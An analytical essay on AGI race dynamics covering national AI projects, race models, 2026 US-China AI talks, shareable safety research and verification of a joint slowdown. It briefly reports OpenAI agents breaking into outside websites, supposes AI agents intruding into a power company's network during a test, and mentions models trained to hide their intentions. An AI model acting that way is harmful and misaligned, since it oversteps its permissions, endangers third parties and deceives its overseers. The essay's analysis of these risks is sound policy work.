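Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated that the United States could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, given ample political support, Apollo-sized spending and the country's AI chips under one organisation. That is 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, and roughly two years ahead of the trend. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo programme cost about twice that.

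Consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as many chips, which Berg and Ho think would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. Chips can only be pooled once, so this gain could not be repeated. Starting larger runs a year earlier also would not necessarily advance progress by a year. Laboratories usually increase the size of their runs gradually and use medium-sized ones to find problems, and Berg and Ho accept that this takes time that more money cannot eliminate.

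Private spending has since overtaken the budgets they considered. The four biggest American spenders planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than two and a half times what a project on Apollo's scale would spend in a year. Much of that money pays for serving customers, but a government project would now add less new money relative to private spending than it would have in 2025, so more of its effect would have to come from merging the rival efforts.

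Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging Western AGI projects might not increase the American lead over China. Pooling chips would speed up research, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might also respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

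A larger lead could also slow development, because a country far ahead could pause when its systems become dangerous and still stay ahead. But Forethought points out that a government that had justified the project as a race against China would find it politically hard to stop near the end. Forethought tentatively thinks a single project would be harmful overall, mainly because it would give a few people too much power, but warns readers not to be confident either way.

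Forethought also suggests a compromise in which one body would carry out only pretraining, the most expensive stage, and safety tests. It would then share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would refine and sell them. This would avoid duplicated training runs and leave room for different ideas at later stages, but the companies would all depend on the same base model and inherit any mistakes in it.

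Security is another argument for merging. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese state has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better government help, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought also sees no reason why the government could not secure several companies.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a rival would see an AGI Manhattan Project as an attempt to gain permanent dominance and would probably try to sabotage it before it succeeded. The sabotage would start with spying and cyberattacks and could, in the extreme case, extend to attacks on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Schmidt and Wang had both earlier urged Washington to compete harder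 with China.

A large project would be easy to notice. Berg and Ho estimate that their training run would need 7.4 gigawatts if it took place at a single site, which is more than New York City uses on average. But an attack on a data centre could start a war, and Beijing wouldn't risk that unless it took AGI much more seriously than it did in 2025. Less risky responses, such as spying, are more likely. Soviet spies were inside the original Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test.

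### A CERN for AI

Some people would prefer an AGI laboratory owned by many countries. Their usual model is CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva, whose member states share the cost of accelerators that few of them would build alone. A shared institution can also include rival teams. Two teams built and run separate general-purpose detectors on CERN's largest accelerator, and both reported finding the Higgs boson in July 2012, so each result supported the other.

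Proposals that use CERN's name have very different aims. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. Its purpose is safety, and it would probably slow progress by removing every competitor. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European laboratory to help the continent catch up, which would add another rival. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines an AGI project run jointly by governments, but presents the work as unfinished.

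Particle physics research is much easier to share than AGI research. CERN publishes its results, and a discovery such as the Higgs boson gives no member a commercial or military advantage. A country that joined an international AGI laboratory could use what it learned there in a rival project of its own. International institutions also take time to set up. CERN's first accelerator began operating in 1957, three years after the organisation was founded, and AI companies replace their best models several times in that span.

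### How rivalry changes the pace

The model of four laboratories assumes that effort is fixed, but rivalry changes it. Companies spend partly because their competitors do, and investors will fund several attempts at a prize that only one may win. A merged project would have to persuade a legislature to fund it when no competitor was visibly catching up, or justify the funding by pointing to a foreign rival.

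Rivalry also tempts companies to skip precautions. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race as a fixed number of steps. A careful company spends extra on safety and advances one step per round, while a careless one moves faster but risks a disaster in which it loses everything. In a 30-step race, a careless company that is 1.5 times as fast finishes in 20 rounds instead of 30. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same structure.

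*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here e measures enmity between teams, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

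Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against that, it wins one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

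Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that information can increase the risk. With two teams and the same values, the risk rises from zero to 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. They conclude that mergers and friendlier relations usually reduce the danger.

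The model does not include time, so it cannot show whether AGI arrives sooner with five teams than with two. It also assumes that there is one winner, that safety is decided only once and that all teams are equally hostile to one another. OpenAI and DeepSeek, by contrast, release models every few months and can change course after each one. The model helps explain why laboratories might take risks that none of them wants, but its percentages are not forecasts.

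Gan models how long AI development takes when laboratories choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all of them. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories bound by a common rule that maximises their joint profits would take 69 months.

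The difference comes from how much safety each laboratory demands in return for a month's delay. Under a common rule, it is worth waiting if the month reduces the total hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory waits only if the reduction is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of laboratories, κ is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the winner's share of the total value. The first term is larger than r because each laboratory counts only its own share of the damage. With Gan's values the threshold is about 8.3 per cent for the racers and 0.25 per cent under the common rule. More rivals raise it further. Two laboratories take nearly 28 months, and four or five take less than 15.

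These figures are illustrative. The 18 months is an assumption, and Gan chose the value of κ that would produce it. The scenario starts with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which gives everyone an unusually strong reason to slow down. The model leaves out income from customers before the end, though real companies need it to pay for their chips. Each added laboratory brings its own compute, so the results do not show what happens when laboratories divide a fixed supply of compute.

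Gan's result on openness and the table of four laboratories can both be right, though they seem to conflict. In Gan's result, laboratories that all published their findings immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead by working harder. In the table, sharing makes the group faster. Sharing makes each experiment more useful to everyone, but also gives a company less reason to pay for it. Which effect is stronger depends on why companies do research. Those that expect to earn money from customers even without a lead would have reason to keep doing it.

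Fear of catastrophe may not be enough to stop a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two companies whose capabilities can advance faster than safety research. When the danger is low, two evenly matched companies cannot sustain a permanent agreement to slow down, and even very fast progress on safety does not remove the incentive to race.

Rivalry slows research in some ways. It encourages secrecy, so laboratories repeat one another's work, and it leads to chip controls, which leave many of China's researchers without the computing power to test their ideas. For now, the money that rivalry attracts probably matters more, since American spending on AI has grown enormously and methods still leak within months. That could change if companies became much better at keeping secrets.

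Controls that hold a rival back may also make it less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players who were behind chose the fast, unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Many chose it even when the risk to themselves could reach 90 per cent. People in a simple game have much less to lose than a company or a government, but the result is a reason to doubt that a trailing laboratory will take more care as it falls further behind.

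## Can the two countries cooperate on safety while they compete?

China and the United States can cooperate on some safety problems while they compete, because neither gains if the other mistakes an AI accident for an attack. In 2026 the two governments began a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, but the warning channel was still not working in mid-November. Researchers from the two countries have been meeting for longer, but their effect on policy is less obvious. A joint slowdown would be much harder to arrange, because each government would have to check what was happening in the other's data centres and China would have to accept staying behind.

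### What the governments agreed in 2026

There was little official cooperation when the year began. In 2024 the two governments had agreed that a human would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. That November, Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation that would set rules for everyone, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

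Official contact resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology. The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

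Xi visited Washington later that month. He and Trump agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments described this agreement in similar terms but gave the technology different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, still used "artificial intelligence". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the talks are not limited to AI far beyond human ability.

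The governments differ more over how far the talks should go. Trump said he did not want to open up American AI work to China, because the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most estimates from late 2026 put the lead at six or seven months. Kratsios warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xi had proposed something close to such governance a year earlier.

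Neither government said what would count as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word covered a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the incident channel was not yet operational. Senior officials were still contacting each other directly.

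Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued its rule on overseas data centres. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

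The military agreement would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024 if both sides meant it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that nuclear weapons are probably the only case in which both countries would give up the military advantages of AI. The wording Bessent reported does not disprove this, because an officer who spends five seconds approving a machine's list of targets is still "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

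The leaders announced no major breakthrough in Shenzhen, but United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of talks would take place on 27 November, again as part of the trade negotiations. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Attaching the dialogue to the trade talks gives it regular meetings and senior officials. But the trade truce has a January deadline, and trade talks are most likely to stop in a crisis, when a warning channel would be most useful.

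### Contact between researchers

Unofficial contact has continued through several crises in relations between the two governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, with money from private foundations. They also wrote a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same terms side by side. This is useful because two officials discussing an incident need to know whether they mean the same thing by "autonomous".

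The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao, who founded the Yao Class at Tsinghua. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about its ability to do any of these things. In July 2025 they met in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive people.

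The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has 88 signatories from 11 countries, including China and the United States. It covers research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also says that rivals can share some safety work because the work gives nobody much of a competitive edge, just as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

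China has also taken part in international reviews of the evidence. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences represented China on the advisory panel of the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led and published in January 2025. Time magazine reported that China backed the second edition, published in February 2026, and that the United States did not. That month the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI over American objections, with two members from China and two from the United States. American researchers contributed to both projects without their government's support.

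In the China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, claims that research cooperation on AI governance "intensified" while policy cooperation broke down. Li shows that research cooperation survived, but the evidence that it grew is weaker. Three of the five International Dialogues took place between October 2023 and September 2024, before Trump returned to office, and only two had followed by the time Li wrote. The glossary also dates from 2024. The Singapore Consensus was new in 2025, as was a joint paper on AI safety by the Carnegie Endowment, an Oxford research group and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, but a few new projects do not establish a trend. A yearly count of safety papers with authors in both countries would be a better test, and Li doesn't give one.

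Li also wrote that no bilateral framework for AI cooperation had emerged and that one might not emerge under Trump. This was accurate for 2025, but the September agreement soon created a thin framework.

It is hard to tell whether the researchers helped bring this about. Bessent's aims of testing models before release and keeping humans in command resemble what scientists at the dialogues had recommended. But OpenAI's agents had broken into outside websites that summer, which gave both governments a more immediate reason to talk. Li also acknowledges that the Americans who attend these dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy are largely separate groups. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, so their views may carry more weight in Beijing, but the American participants can't always tell whether they are hearing a Chinese colleague's own views.

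### What can rivals safely share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Most kinds of safety work include some parts that are much easier to share than others.

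| Kind of work | Easier to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | How to run a test and report the results | Dangerous tasks with automatic scoring |
| Incident reports | What happened and how the developer stopped it | Software flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Verification tools | Designs that both sides can inspect | Details of a country's own chips and models |
| Alignment techniques | Ways to detect deception | Training methods that also make models more useful |

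Sharing evaluation methods can be risky because an automatically scored test can also be used as training material. For instance, American and British evaluators asked models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. A Chinese laboratory with the same tasks and scoring program could use them to train a model to attack browsers by trial and error. The evaluators could safely explain how many attempts each model had and whether its safeguards were switched off. Those details would help Chinese evaluators run comparable tests without giving them the attacks.

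Bessent's proposed exchange could therefore be useful even if both countries kept their most dangerous tests secret. China might still learn more from it than the United States would, because American evaluators can already download and test most of the leading Chinese models, while Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with closed American ones.

**Incident reports** matter most when one country could mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

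Washington would have to back up a phone call with evidence that is hard to fake, such as detailed logs of what the agents did, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. To use invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials thought an accident and an attack equally likely, and expected to receive convincing logs after 80 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of attacks. Receiving the logs would then raise the probability of an accident from 50 to 80 per cent. The example shows why the two governments should agree in advance on what evidence to send. The logs would also reveal how the agents got in, so the company that owned the network would need to repair it before anyone else saw the logs.

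Verification tools are ways to check whether a country is keeping a promise, for example about the size of its training runs. They do little to make models stronger, and rivals have a particular reason to design them together, since neither would trust a sealed device that the other had built. The main risk is that a country might also use them to spy.

The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. In 1986 scientists working with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, installed earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites, and the results helped them agree on how to verify a treaty limiting the size of tests. Limits on AI training would need a different method of verification, because training runs don't shake the ground hundreds of miles away as underground nuclear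 explosions do.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, is the hardest kind of safety work to separate from ordinary AI progress. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of which behaviour was better. They saw it as safety research, but OpenAI later used the approach to turn its language models into ChatGPT. A company that shared a better method of this kind with a rival might also help the rival improve its products.

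Even so, a country might want its rival to have some of these techniques. In the 1960s American officials spoke openly about the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt them. In the early 1990s the United States refused to help China with similar locks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studied these decisions, argues that simple safety technologies are easier to share because the recipient needs only the general idea. Sharing complex ones requires experts to work closely together, and they may reveal secrets about the weapons.

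By Ding's reasoning, an American laboratory could safely tell a Chinese one that a certain kind of training makes models hide their intentions. Sending engineers to fix the problem would be riskier, because they would have to discuss how both laboratories train their models.

### Could they slow down together?

Cooperation on safety would not necessarily slow AI development. Better tests and fewer accidents could let companies release powerful models sooner and persuade more customers to trust them. Slowing development would require a limit, such as a maximum size for training runs or a compulsory delay before release.

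Calls for such a limit have come mainly from Americans, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who made his proposal in September 2026, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Trump has been inconsistent. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026), he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". In his Shenzhen speech, Trump opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Chinese officials have supported talks about risk, but Amodei's proposal did not change China's aim of catching up.

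The usual objection to a joint slowdown is that it would reward whoever cheated. If American companies kept to a limit while a Chinese laboratory secretly ignored it, the Chinese laboratory could take the lead. China would have the same worry about the United States, which has far more chips it could use to break the limit.

How much a country could gain by cheating depends on how long it went undetected. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries agree to halve their speed. If China secretly continued at full speed, it would gain half a month on the United States every month and catch up after 14 months. If inspectors discovered this after six months, the American lead would have shrunk from seven months to four. If the United States had cheated instead, its lead would have grown to ten months. So an agreement could survive imperfect inspection if inspectors found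 large violations within months. They would have less time if AI had begun to speed up its own development, because a few months of cheating could then produce a much larger advantage.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later hand over its training records, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run on a trusted computer to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would not need to check every chip. If a secret run used a share f of a country's chips and the inspectors checked n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one chip from that run would be

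1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the run used 1 per cent of the chips, checking 300 would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

Inspection works only for chips the inspectors know about. Smuggling and renting chips abroad already make China's supply hard to estimate, and the more chips China makes for itself, the less inspectors will learn from American sales records. A limit on the size of training runs would also leave researchers free to look for better methods in small experiments. Inspectors could hardly monitor those, so algorithms would keep improving and a run of the permitted size would produce a stronger model each year.

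The best reply to the objection is that the leading country can slow down somewhat without trusting the other. A country with a seven-month lead could spend two of those months on extra safety work and still be ahead. But several American companies are much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, so one that waited two months could be overtaken unless the others waited too. An agreement among American companies would be easier to enforce than one with China, because the companies answer to the same government and courts.

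A longer slowdown would need China's consent, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Beijing is unlikely to accept limits on its AI development. Freezing both countries at their current level would preserve the American lead. Chinese officials could also reasonably suspect Anthropic's motives, since it wants tighter chip controls as well as slower frontier development. Washington might persuade them by offering more chips in return for inspections, but those chips would help China catch up if the agreement collapsed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold talks, but Chan considers a grand bargain or arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
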